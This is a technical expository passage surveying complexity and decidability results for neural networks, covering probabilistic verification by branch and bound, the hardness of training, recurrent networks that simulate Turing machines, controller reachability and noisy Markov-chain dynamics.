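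Networks with a known structure can also be easier to analyse. *Competing with sampling*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. The NP-hardness result means only that no efficient method can find and use such structure in every network, unless P = NP (or, for randomised methods, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms).

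### Comparing the probability with a threshold

A safety standard might require proof, rather than 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below some limit. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present an algorithm that can prove this. It divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each one. It adds the probability of each box where failure is certain to a lower bound on the failure probability, and subtracts the probability of each box where failure is impossible from an upper bound. It then splits the undecided boxes and repeats the process.

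The two-unit network's output is always at least 1 on the box with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, which has probability 0.007. The output is always below 1 on the box with both inputs between 0 and 0.4, which has probability 0.024. The probability that the output is at least 1 must therefore lie between 0.007 and 0.976. Splitting the input space further brings both bounds towards the true value of about 0.48.

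Independent Gaussian inputs suit this method because the probability that an input falls in a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer at the front of the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

The algorithm's running time depends heavily on the number of inputs, whereas listing activation patterns becomes slow as the number of units grows. Boetius and colleagues tested networks with up to 10,000 hidden units, but none with more than eight inputs. The algorithm solved seven of eight problems within an hour on their own benchmark, which uses census data. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, since their implementation doesn't account for rounding errors.

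Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops with a correct answer if the probability differs from the threshold and the output has zero probability of landing exactly on the event's boundary. It can still take exponential time to stop. In the three-variable example, if the probability is above 4.5/8 and below 5.5/8, the count must be 5. For n variables, binary search finds the count with about n such comparisons, so comparing the probability with a threshold is as hard as counting, even when the two are never equal.

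When the probability equals the threshold, the algorithm may never stop. An example is the question of whether the first unit of the two-unit network exceeds the second with probability at least 1/2. The probability is exactly 1/2 by symmetry, so the answer is yes. But no finite set of boxes can fill the region x₁ > x₂, so the lower bound stays below 1/2 and the upper bound stays above it. Boetius and colleagues suggest moving the threshold slightly, which is usually acceptable in practice but changes the question.

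Some cases of equality are decidable. The methods of the previous section can decide whether the probability of exceeding a limit is exactly 0. For inputs that are uniform on a box with rational sides, every region of a network with rational weights has a rational volume, so an algorithm can calculate the probability exactly and compare it with the given value. But the exact answer may be impractically long. Myrisiotis constructs networks that have descriptions of length about n log n. For one uniform input, the average squared output of such a network is a fraction whose denominator has at least about 2ⁿ bits.

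Gaussian volumes are generally not rational, so they can't be compared exactly in this way. Myrisiotis studies the related problem of deciding whether some network built from a given list of weights has an average squared error below a threshold. This problem is NP^PP-complete for both uniform and Gaussian inputs if the smallest error is guaranteed to be either at most the threshold or above it by a stated amount. That makes it roughly as hard as guessing a solution and then checking it by comparing a count with a threshold. Without the guarantee, Myrisiotis proves that the Gaussian problem is at least this hard but gives no upper bound, so the theorem leaves open whether any algorithm can decide it.

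### Matching sampling without randomness

Sampling achieves a small additive error quickly, but it uses random numbers and has a small chance of failing. A natural goal is a deterministic algorithm that is as accurate and nearly as fast.

Such an algorithm can't just run the network on a fixed list of test inputs. For any list of reasonable length, there is a network that outputs 0 on and very near those inputs and 1 almost everywhere else. The algorithm couldn't distinguish it from a network that always outputs 0. Similarly, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the volume of a convex body if it can learn about the body only by asking an oracle about individual points, though randomised algorithms can, according to *Computing Multi-Homogeneous Bezout Numbers is Hard*. These arguments don't apply to an algorithm that reads the weights.

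Estimating a probability by reading a network's weights is related to the question of whether randomness ever makes an otherwise infeasible problem feasible, which is central to complexity theory. Consider a randomised algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least 2/3. For a fixed question, the algorithm becomes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose inputs are coin flips. The circuit outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. A deterministic method that estimates this probability to within 0.1 therefore finds the right answer.

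ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs can simulate all of this. Ramps turn the inputs into coin flips, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". A moderate ramp slope is enough, since K = 100m keeps the total error below 0.004 for m coin flips. A deterministic polynomial-time method that matched sampling on every ReLU network would therefore make randomness unnecessary for every efficient algorithm of this kind.

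Complexity theorists write this conclusion as prBPP = prP. P stands for deterministic polynomial time, and BPP for randomised polynomial time with a bounded chance of error. The "pr" stands for "promise", because the algorithm only has to work on inputs that meet a stated condition, such as being a circuit that answers "yes" with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. Conversely, if prBPP = prP, a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the probability for any ReLU network with Gaussian inputs to within any fixed additive error.

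Most complexity theorists expect that prBPP = prP, so the link doesn't suggest that such a method is impossible. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1997 that randomness is unnecessary if some problems solvable in exponential time require circuits of exponential size, which is widely believed. But a proof that the method exists would be a major theorem. Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson showed in 2002 that removing randomness in this way would imply that certain problems have no polynomial-size circuits, a kind of result that researchers had long found very hard to prove.

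ARC hopes to match sampling by reasoning from a network's structure. It thinks accurate estimates for every possible program are too much to ask for without an explanation. Under its proposed principle, the estimator therefore gets a short explanation of the network's structure, and its error is averaged over a randomly chosen part of the problem. For networks with random weights, ARC needs no explanation and uses statistics called cumulants.

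## Proofs that the outcome of training cannot be predicted in general

To predict before training which function it will produce, we would need to know whether any weights fit the data and which weights the training procedure reaches. Several theorems show that, in the worst case, either question can be extremely hard, and sometimes impossible, to answer. These theorems rest on very different assumptions, and most no longer apply once we fix the data distribution and the maximum training time.

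### Whether good weights exist

As Hankala and colleagues noted, an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network has weights that bring its error down to a given threshold. This problem is among the hardest in a complexity class called ∃ℝ (the "existential theory of the reals"). A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if an efficient algorithm can translate it into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class lies between NP and PSPACE, and most complexity theorists expect it to differ from both.

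*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that the training problem is in ∃ℝ and at least as hard as everything else in it. The polynomials come from the constraints that training examples place on the weights. A network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation or biases multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are its two weights. Zero error on a training example with input 1 and target 1 therefore requires ab = 1. In larger networks, other examples can force one weight to be the sum of two others. These two kinds of constraint are enough for all of polynomial arithmetic. Since 1/x − 1/(x + 1) equals 1/(x² + x), a few additions and inversions produce x², and squares give products because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y².

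The theorem holds even if the network has one hidden layer and three outputs, the data are all 0s and 1s, and the target error is zero. However, Abrahamsen and colleagues had to choose carefully which units connect to which. If every connection were present, their examples would be trivial to train.

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023) removed this weakness in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*. Their networks are fully connected, with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs, and the data contain only 13 different target values. With one output, the problem is in NP. They also proved that some whole-number data sets can be fitted perfectly only if some weights are irrational.

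Real computers can't store irrational weights. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) therefore ask whether good weights exist among the fractions with reasonably short descriptions. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, where a computer can check proposed weights quickly. It is #P-hard for activations such as x², because numbers can become extremely long in a deep network. For example, a hundred layers of squaring turn 3 into a number with about 2 × 10³⁰ binary digits.

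In all of these proofs, an adversary picks the data and the network is too small to memorise them. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that if there are more hidden units than data points, an exact fit always exists unless two points have the same input and different targets. Independent Gaussian inputs are all different with probability 1, so a network that wide can fit them exactly. The proofs also concern the exact minimum error. Abrahamsen and colleagues didn't know whether getting within a small tolerance of the minimum is equally hard.

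### The same question for networks with loops

*On the Non-Existence of a Universal Learning Algorithm for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wiklicky, 1993) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network and task, whether good weights exist. Recurrent networks are those whose outputs can feed back into their inputs. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm solves all polynomial equations in whole numbers, which also makes training with sine activations undecidable. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of that fact in 1970, settling Hilbert's tenth problem.

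Wiklicky's construction turns a weight into a whole number. A signal of 1 enters a loop with weight w, between 0 and 1, and each trip around the loop multiplies the signal by w. A counter records the number of trips after which the signal is still above a threshold such as 0.1. With w = 0.5 the signal takes the values 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the count stops at 3. With w = 0.9 it stops at 21, and weights closer to 1 give counts as large as we like. Other units multiply and add the counts to evaluate the polynomial in a given equation. The learning task is to produce an output that eventually settles at 0, and suitable weights exist exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution.

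The outcome of training can't be predicted in general here because the recurrent network's loop can run for any number of steps, which lets a single weight stand for a whole number of any size. A feed-forward ReLU network has no such mechanism. If the recurrent network may run for only 1,000 steps, no count exceeds 1,000, and an algorithm can try every combination of counts. Fixing the data distribution wouldn't make the outcome predictable, since the task already has just one input pattern.

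### Gradient descent as a computer

Even when good weights exist, training may not find them. Online gradient descent takes one training example at a time and moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on that example. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang proved in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2019) that this process can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

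The construction stores one bit in each weight, with +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit that the process hasn't computed yet. Take a single ReLU unit with weight w, the squared error (y − ReLU(wx))² and a learning rate of 1. If wx is negative, the unit is off and the weight stays the same. If wx is positive, the weight changes by −2(wx − y)x. Two training examples are then enough to flip a bit:

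| Training example | If w starts at −1 | If w starts at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = −2 | w stays at −1 | w moves to −5 |
| x = −1/2, y = −3/2 | w moves to +1 | w moves to −1 |

The first example changes the weight only if the bit is true, so the ReLU works like an "if" statement. Longer sequences of examples copy a bit from one weight to another, or compute NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

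Each pass through the data evaluates a whole circuit, copies its output bits back to the inputs and clears the other bits, so the next pass applies the circuit to the new bits. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether repeatedly applying a circuit ever produces a given string of bits. It is therefore PSPACE-hard to decide whether a particular weight ever becomes positive during training, even for a network with a single hidden ReLU unit.

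The question is still decidable, because the weights in the construction need only a limited number of bits, so training must eventually return to an earlier state. But with 50 bits, that can take about 10¹⁵ passes.

The construction fails without the ReLU. In linear regression with squared error, each update multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so a full pass through the data can be combined into one operation of the same form. Ignoring rounding, repeated squaring then gives the result of a trillion passes with about 80 more matrix multiplications.

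The overall result of training may be predictable even when the exact weights are hard to predict. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove their main theorem for support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier than neural networks. The weights get close to the best possible weights over time despite the complicated computation, but their small movements around that point are hard to predict.

The adversary in this proof chooses the training examples and their order, and training may run for exponentially many passes. If the number of passes is polynomially bounded, we can predict these weights in polynomial time by running the training. If the examples arrive in random order, the sequences no longer work as intended, so the proof doesn't apply, though this doesn't show that prediction becomes easy.

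### Networks that imitate other learners

Training can be this complex even on random data if someone can design the network's initial weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *On the universality of deep learning*, study stochastic gradient descent in which each step uses one new example, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They show that for any efficient learning algorithm, there is a polynomial-size network whose training reproduces, in polynomially many steps, what the algorithm does. For example, if the algorithm predicts labels with 90% accuracy, the trained network will be about as accurate.

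Some of the network's weights serve as memory. The rest of the network is a fixed circuit that reads the memory and the new example and calculates what the algorithm would store next. Abbe and Sandon arrange the connections so that the gradient changes the right memory weights by the right amounts and leaves the circuit intact. The construction still works if small errors disturb every weight at every step, so it doesn't require infinite precision.

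Parity is a good test case. Each input is a list of n values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at certain hidden positions. Each example gives one linear equation about which positions matter, so the positions can be found by solving slightly more than n of these equations. Abbe and Sandon's networks can imitate this method.

They also prove that training fails to learn parities if each step averages the gradient over a very large batch and there is a little noise. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the averaged gradient is nearly the same whichever input positions determine the parity, and the noise hides the remaining difference. The 2026 paper *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* uses parities to show that full-batch gradient descent can't efficiently learn everything that a moderately wide ReLU network can represent.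 It notes that most targets could still be easy to learn.

*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) avoids the problem with averages by using exact gradients on a fixed data set. The first step copies all the labels into the weights. After that, each step of a modified form of gradient descent carries out one step of any chosen program that always halts.

Even when the data distribution is fixed and the number of steps is limited, training can carry out any efficient computation. The initial network is still chosen adversarially, and it doesn't resemble the randomly initialised networks that people normally train. Predicting the result of such training is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. This suggests that there is no general way to speed up the prediction dramatically by computing in parallel.

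However, one slow method works for every network, whereas no such method exists for a truly undecidable problem. If we know the data distribution and the number of training steps, we can run the whole training procedure many times on fresh data and count how often a checkable outcome occurs, such as the trained network giving a certain label to a certain image. The share of runs with that outcome estimates its probability, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error just as it does for random inputs.

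### Perfect loss minimisers

Some papers claim that questions about training feed-forward networks or other learners are undecidable or uncomputable. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, prove that no algorithm can return weights that minimise the error, even approximately, for every data set.

A smaller example shows why. Let f(x) = ReLU(wx), with a target of 1 at x = 1 and a target of c, close to 1, at x = −1. The unit can be on for only one of the two inputs, so it is best to fit the larger target. The best weight is therefore 1 if c is below 1 and −c if c is above 1. Suppose an algorithm receives c as a series of better and better approximations. If c is exactly 1, the algorithm has to output a weight while the approximations it has read still allow c to be slightly above or below 1. In at least one of those two cases, that weight is far from the best one.

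Lee and colleagues proved that, for a network with three inputs, three hidden ReLU units and at least 14 data points, no algorithm can guarantee weights within a distance of 4 from a minimiser. The theorem is about the weights, and different weights can give the same function.

This obstacle comes from data with unlimited precision. If c is a fraction, a computer can compare it with 1 directly. Random data also remove the difficulty in the small example, because a value of c drawn from a continuous distribution equals 1 with probability 0, and enough digits will show whether it is above or below 1. When c is very close to 1, both weights give nearly the same error, so someone who only wants a low error can use either. A training run with a step limit doesn't have to find an exact minimiser, and we can predict its result by running it.

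### Algorithms that always underfit

Sehra, Flores and Montañez, in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, prove that no method can determine, for every learning algorithm, whether it will keep underfitting a data set however long it trains. They say a model underfits if it has taken in less information from the data than a full description of the data requires.

The proof works like that of Rice's theorem. The learning algorithm starts with a model that always outputs 0, then runs an arbitrary program P. If P stops, the algorithm memorises the data, so it underfits forever exactly when P never stops.

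The proof requires a learning algorithm that can contain any program P and train without limit. It works with a single training example, so fixing the data distribution doesn't make the question decidable. Limiting the number of computing steps does, but limiting the number of training iterations is not enough in general, because one iteration might run P forever. In ordinary neural network training, each iteration takes a known amount of work, so either limit is enough. Sehra and colleagues add that the question may also be decidable for special classes of algorithms, such as those with a fixed capacity.

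### Learnability and set theory

Shai Ben-David and four co-authors published the best-known result of this type in 2019, in *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*. The learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution over finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and must name a finite set that contains nearly all of the probability. ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor disprove that some learner can do this reliably with a number of samples that doesn't depend on the distribution.

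The answer depends on how many real numbers there are. The continuum hypothesis, which is independent of ZFC, states that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. If it is true, we can arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an order where each has only countably many predecessors, and number those predecessors 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner finds the sample point that comes last in this order and outputs it together with its predecessors, up to the highest-numbered one in the sample. The resulting set is finite and contains the whole sample. Just two sample points determine this set, so it is unlikely to miss much of the distribution. If there are vastly more real numbers than the hypothesis allows, no learner works.

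This differs from the undecidability of the halting problem, because the "learner" can be any mathematical function, including one that no computer could calculate. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) argues that the problem isn't really undecidable, since no algorithm solves it. If the set of possible inputs is countable, such as all the numbers a computer could write down, a simple algorithm solves the problem by listing the possible inputs in order and outputting everything up to the sampled input that comes latest in the list. If we know the distribution, we can specify a suitable set without seeing any data.

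In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) give another task whose learnability is independent of ZFC. The learner sees only positive examples and may not use randomness. A randomised learner provably succeeds at the same task. They also show that ZFC gives an exact test for learnability whenever the set of possible inputs is countable, so the independence again requires an uncountable set of inputs.

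*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows, by a reduction from the halting problem, that learnability can also be undecidable in the ordinary sense. In this proof, the collection of functions that the learner chooses from is unbounded. For yes-or-no labels, a collection is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many points its functions can label in every possible way. No algorithm can check this for every collection that a program can describe. But a ReLU network with a fixed number of units always has a finite VC dimension, so its functions are always learnable in this statistical sense, even if gradient descent fails to learn them.

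## Networks whose outputs feed back into their inputs

A feed-forward network always stops. If we feed its outputs back in as inputs, with no limit on the number of rounds, the same network can carry out any computer program. Controllers work in this kind of loop. A network that drives a car takes in the position and speed, outputs an acceleration, and a moment later takes in the new position and speed.

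Running a ReLU network for a fixed number of rounds, even a thousand, amounts to running one very deep feed-forward network, so questions about those rounds are decidable. Undecidability arises when we ask whether something *ever* happens, with no limit on the number of rounds.

### A memory in the digits of one number

A program may need any amount of memory, but a network has a fixed number of units. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag solved this problem by storing the memory in the digits of a unit's value. Their activation function is a ReLU capped at 1, σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

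A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. We can store the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the head, with the nearest cell on top. Moving the head transfers the top symbol of one stack to the other.

Each stack of bits becomes one number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. (Bournez and colleagues use the same digits in their narrow networks.) The stack operations are then simple formulas:

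- σ(4q − 2) reads the top bit.
- σ(4q) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.
- 4q − 2b − 1 removes the top bit, b.
- (q + 2b + 1)/4 adds a new bit b on top.

A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is encoded as q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top bit gives 4q − 2 = 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1. Removing that bit gives 4q − 3 = 1/4, the code for a stack with a single 0.

The stack is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1, so its value is below 1/2 if the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 if the top bit is 1. Ordinary binary would not work, because 0.0111…1 and 0.1000…0 can be as close as we like even though their first bits differ, and a continuous activation can't separate them.

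A few more units, with values 0 or 1, record which instruction comes next. To use q only when a control bit c is 1, the network computes σ(q + c − 1), which equals q if c is 1 and 0 if c is 0. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program supplied as data. Deciding whether that network ever signals that it has finished is the halting problem.

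Their construction uses rational weights. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) points out that idealised networks with arbitrary real weights can recognise patterns that no computer can. The infinitely many digits of a single weight could list the answers to every halting question, though nobody could find out what value that weight should have.

The memory also needs more precision as it stores more bits, because each bit takes one base-4 digit and the standard 64-bit number format holds only 26 of these digits. On a physical computer, the network therefore has finitely many states, so whether it ever reaches a target is decidable in principle. But three 64-bit numbers allow about 6 × 10⁵⁷ states, too many to check one by one.

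### Undecidability with three inputs

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) studies a ReLU network that controls a physical system, called the plant. The reachability problem is to decide whether the combined system, starting from some state in a given set, ever enters a given target set, such as the states in which a collision occurs. The paper proves that this problem is undecidable even if the plant only turns the network's output into the next state.

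Their proof stores the memory in whole numbers of unlimited size. A two-counter machine has a program and two counters, A and B, that start at 0. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it (unless it is already 0), or jumps to another line if it is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide which of them stop. Here is a small program:

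- Line 0: add 1 to A.
- Line 1: if A is 0, jump to line 3.
- Line 2: if B is 0, jump to line 1.
- Line 3: stop.

If we write the state as (line, A, B), the run goes (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and then alternates between the last two states forever. If line 0 adds 1 to B instead, the run goes (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (3, 0, 1) and stops. These cases are easy because a state repeats or the program ends. In general, the counters can keep growing without any state ever repeating.

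A ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs can compute the next state from the present one. It first has to detect which line is active. If p is the current line number, then

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. "Add 1 to A" then becomes A + a, and "subtract 1" becomes ReLU(A − a). For a jump, ReLU(1 − A) is 1 exactly when A is 0, so ReLU(a + ReLU(1 − A) − 1) is 1 exactly when line ℓ is active and A is 0. Schilling and Zimmermann build a block of units for each line and run all the blocks side by side. The inactive blocks copy their inputs, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies.

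Reachability is therefore undecidable for networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. This holds even when the target is just that one output equals a certain number and the starting set is the single point (0, 0, 0), so knowing the input distribution completely does not make the problem decidable.

A single hidden layer is also enough. Schilling and Zimmermann place the six hidden layers side by side as one wide layer and let each round compute one layer of the old network, so seven rounds of the new network match one round of the old one. A 1 that circulates through seven extra units marks the end of each full cycle, so that a half-finished calculation can't count as reaching the target. In this version, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

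The problem is still semi-decidable for such simple plants. If there is only one starting point, we can run the system and wait for a collision. If the starting points form a polyhedron, a ReLU network produces a finite union of polyhedra after each round, so an algorithm can check the rounds in order until it finds a collision.

Engineers can still prove many individual systems safe. A common method is to find a set of states that contains every starting point but no target state, and that the system cannot leave in a single round. In the looping program above, the three states that occur form such a set. Checking whether a proposed polyhedron is such a set involves only one round and is decidable.

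### Noise and the influence of the starting point

Storing memory in the digits of q works only if the arithmetic is almost perfect. Removing a bit multiplies any error in q by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about 0.26 after nine removals, which is more than the gap between the values that encode a 0 and those that encode a 1.

A better code can't fully solve this, according to a theorem of Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*. Their network reads one symbol uₜ per step and updates its state by

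Xₜ₊₁ = σ(WXₜ + h + c·uₜ + Vₜ).

Here σ is a sigmoid-type activation with bounded values, W, h and c are fixed weights, and Vₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. For a given input, the state is a Markov chain. (The weights of a network that trains on fresh random examples form a Markov chain too.)

Suppose a noisy network must answer a yes-or-no question about the string it has read, and must be right with probability at least 1/2 + ε on every string, for some fixed ε above 0. Maass and Sontag prove that this is possible exactly when there is a number k such that the last k symbols determine the answer for every longer string. The network can therefore recognise strings that end with 0, but it cannot recognise strings that begin with 0, even if the designer chooses its size, weights and noise parameters.

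The overlap of two distributions is the probability that they have in common. For a finite list of outcomes, it is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. For densities, it is the area under both curves. Suppose that, for any two current states, the distributions of the next state overlap by at least r.

Now run two copies of the chain from different starting states, with the same input symbols. At each step we can arrange the randomness so that, with probability at least r, both copies draw the same next state from the common part. Once they agree, we give them the same noise and they stay together. The chance that they are still apart after n steps is at most

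(1 − r)ⁿ.

The two copies can differ at step n only if they haven't met, so the probability of any event at that step differs between them by at most the probability that they haven't met. With r = 0.05 and n = 100, the starting point changes the probability of any event by at most 0.6 percentage points.

We can check the bound on the quiet-or-busy sensor. If the sensor is quiet, it stays quiet at the next step with probability 0.9 and becomes busy with probability 0.1. If it is busy, it becomes quiet with probability 0.3 and stays busy with probability 0.7. The overlap is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the bound is multiplied by 0.6 at each step, which is exactly the rate at which this chain approaches its long-run probabilities.

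The same bound limits what the network can recognise. Two strings with different answers must lead to acceptance probabilities at least 2ε apart. With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the symbols before the last 32 can change the acceptance probability by less than 0.2, so two strings that end in the same 32 symbols must have the same answer.

Maass and Sontag assume that the next-state distributions from all states share a common part. Ben-Hur and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. In one of their examples, a three-state chain always moves to one of the other two states, each with probability 1/2. No state is reachable in one step from all three, but any two next-state distributions overlap by 1/2, so the influence of the starting state still halves at every step.

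### How much memory survives in practice

The theorem requires the same level of reliability for strings of every length. Over a limited time, a noisy network can still retain a great deal of information. For example, if a unit stores one bit and noise flips it with probability one in a billion per step, the starting bit keeps 99.8% of its influence after a million steps and about 14% after a billion.

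Larger weights make such flips rarer by making the signal large compared with the noise. Maass and Sontag use this to turn any noiseless feed-forward circuit of threshold gates into a noisy network with the same number of gates that gives nearly the same output with probability as close to 1 as we like. The method works because a feed-forward computation has a fixed number of places where noise can cause an error, whereas a loop that runs forever has infinitely many.

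The shape of the noise also matters. Maass and Pekka Orponen showed earlier that networks whose noise never exceeds a small limit can recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can, such as whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognise this pattern, because the answer can depend on the first symbol. Ben-Hur and colleagues prove that, under very mild conditions on the noise, networks can recognise only patterns that finite-state machines can, so they cannot simulate every Turing machine. The conditions are roughly that the noise gives the next state a bounded probability density.

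These theorems don't cover every noisy network. Maass and Sontag assume that the possible states lie in a bounded region, as they do with sigmoid units. Ordinary ReLU units have no upper limit. A unit that computes 2x plus noise will almost certainly keep its sign forever if it starts at 100 or −100, so no single r works for all pairs of states. The growing counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's networks fall outside the theorem for the same reason.

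### What ergodicity gives

If all next-step distributions overlap by at least r, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution. If there were two, each step would shrink the gap between them, but the gap can't change because both distributions are stationary. The chain is therefore ergodic, so over a long run from any starting point, the frequency of each event approaches its probability under the stationary distribution.

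We can also use the overlap to choose how long to run the network. With r = 0.05, we can run it for 100 steps, record whether the event occurs, and repeat this with fresh noise. With 18,400 repetitions, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error by about 0.01 with 95% confidence. The remaining influence of the starting state adds at most 0.006, so the estimate is within about 0.016 of the long-run probability.

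Ergodicity alone does not give a mixing time. Borovkov, Decrouez and Gilson (2012), in *On stationary distributions of stochastic neural networks*, study model neurons that fire at random, at rates that depend on the spikes of roughly the past tenth of a second. They prove that the network is ergodic. One reason to expect this is that the effect of earlier spikes disappears if no neuron fires for long enough. But with 100 neurons that each fire up to ten times per second, the chance of a silent tenth of a second can be as low as e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the wait for silence would be useless as a guide to the mixing time.

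Ergodicity does not provide a formula for the long-run distribution either. Borovkov and colleagues derive differential equations for it, but can solve them only in a few of the simplest cases. They therefore approximate the network by Markov chains with finitely many states, whose long-run distributions are solutions to large systems of linear equations.

The overlap bound can be very loose for large networks. For example, a unit might have values between −1 and 1, a weight of 1.96 on its own previous value, and noise with variance 1. In the worst case, the two sums before the activation have means 1.96 and −1.96, which gives an overlap of 0.05. For ten such units with no connections between them, the worst-case overlap of the joint state is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound guarantees that the starting state's influence is at most 0.6% only after about nine billion steps. We get a tighter bound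 by running two copies of the network from different starting states and coupling each unit separately with its counterpart. The chance that any of the ten pairs still differs after n steps is at most 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.6% at 145 steps.

### Computing the long-run distribution

Without noise, no algorithm can estimate long-run averages for every iterated network. Schilling and Zimmermann's network runs a program and stays in the same state once the program stops. The fraction of time it spends on the program's last line therefore tends to 1 if the program stops and is 0 otherwise. Estimating the long-run fraction to within 0.4 for every program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

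That argument concerns an algorithm that has to work for all networks, but Stefano Galatolo, Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2011 that even one fixed system can lack a computable long-run distribution, although an algorithm can calculate each step to any precision. One such system moves points around a circle. An algorithm can list intervals that cover every computable point of the circle but not the whole circle, by running all programs in parallel and placing a tiny interval around each position that a program seems to be printing. Points inside the intervals move slightly clockwise, and all other points stay still. Every run then converges to a point that stays still, but no program can calculate the position of any such point.

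A ReLU network can't fail in quite this way if it has rational weights and maps a box with rational corners into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the network maps at least one point in the box to itself. Within each linear region, these fixed points are the solutions of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, so at least one fixed point is rational. A run that starts there stays there, so its long-run distribution is trivial to compute, though runs from other points may never approach that fixed point.

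Noise makes the general problem easier. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Rojas showed in 2012 that adding even a little random noise to a computable system with a bounded state space makes its long-run statistics computable. The noise blurs the fine detail in which the system could encode a computation, so a finite grid of states can approximate the continuous system. If the noise is Gaussian and the map is easy to calculate, the time needed to compute these statistics grows only polynomially with the number of digits wanted.

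This assumes a fixed system and noise level. For ten units with values between 0 and 1 and noise of size 0.01, a grid as fine as the noise has 10²⁰ cells. Sampling avoids the grid, but it is efficient only if the network mixes quickly.

### The exact sequence of probabilities

Some questions about a Markov chain depend on its distribution at each step, and long-run statistics may not answer them. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of using a weather model and today's conditions to ask whether there will be a day with less than a 50% chance of rain. Given today's conditions, the model determines the distribution for each day exactly.

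Deciding whether a probability ever exactly equals a threshold is usually easy if the threshold differs from the long-run value. For a sensor that starts busy, the probability of being busy after n steps is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6ⁿ. This is never exactly 0.4, because the first four values are 1, 0.7, 0.52 and 0.412, and all later ones are below 0.35. In the same way, any bound on the mixing time leaves only finitely many steps to check.

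The difficult case is a threshold equal to the long-run value. Suppose a counter moves around a triangle, and at each step a coin flip decides whether it stays or goes to the next corner. The probability that it is at its starting corner takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 5/16, 11/32 and so on, with a limit of 1/3. The exact formula is

1/3 + (2/3)(1/2)ⁿ cos(nπ/3).

The cosine cycles through the same six values, none of which is 0, so the probability is never exactly 1/3. In larger chains, several such cosine terms can combine, with angles that never repeat. The deviation from the long-run value then keeps shrinking and may keep changing sign, and no amount of calculation directly shows that it will never be exactly 0.

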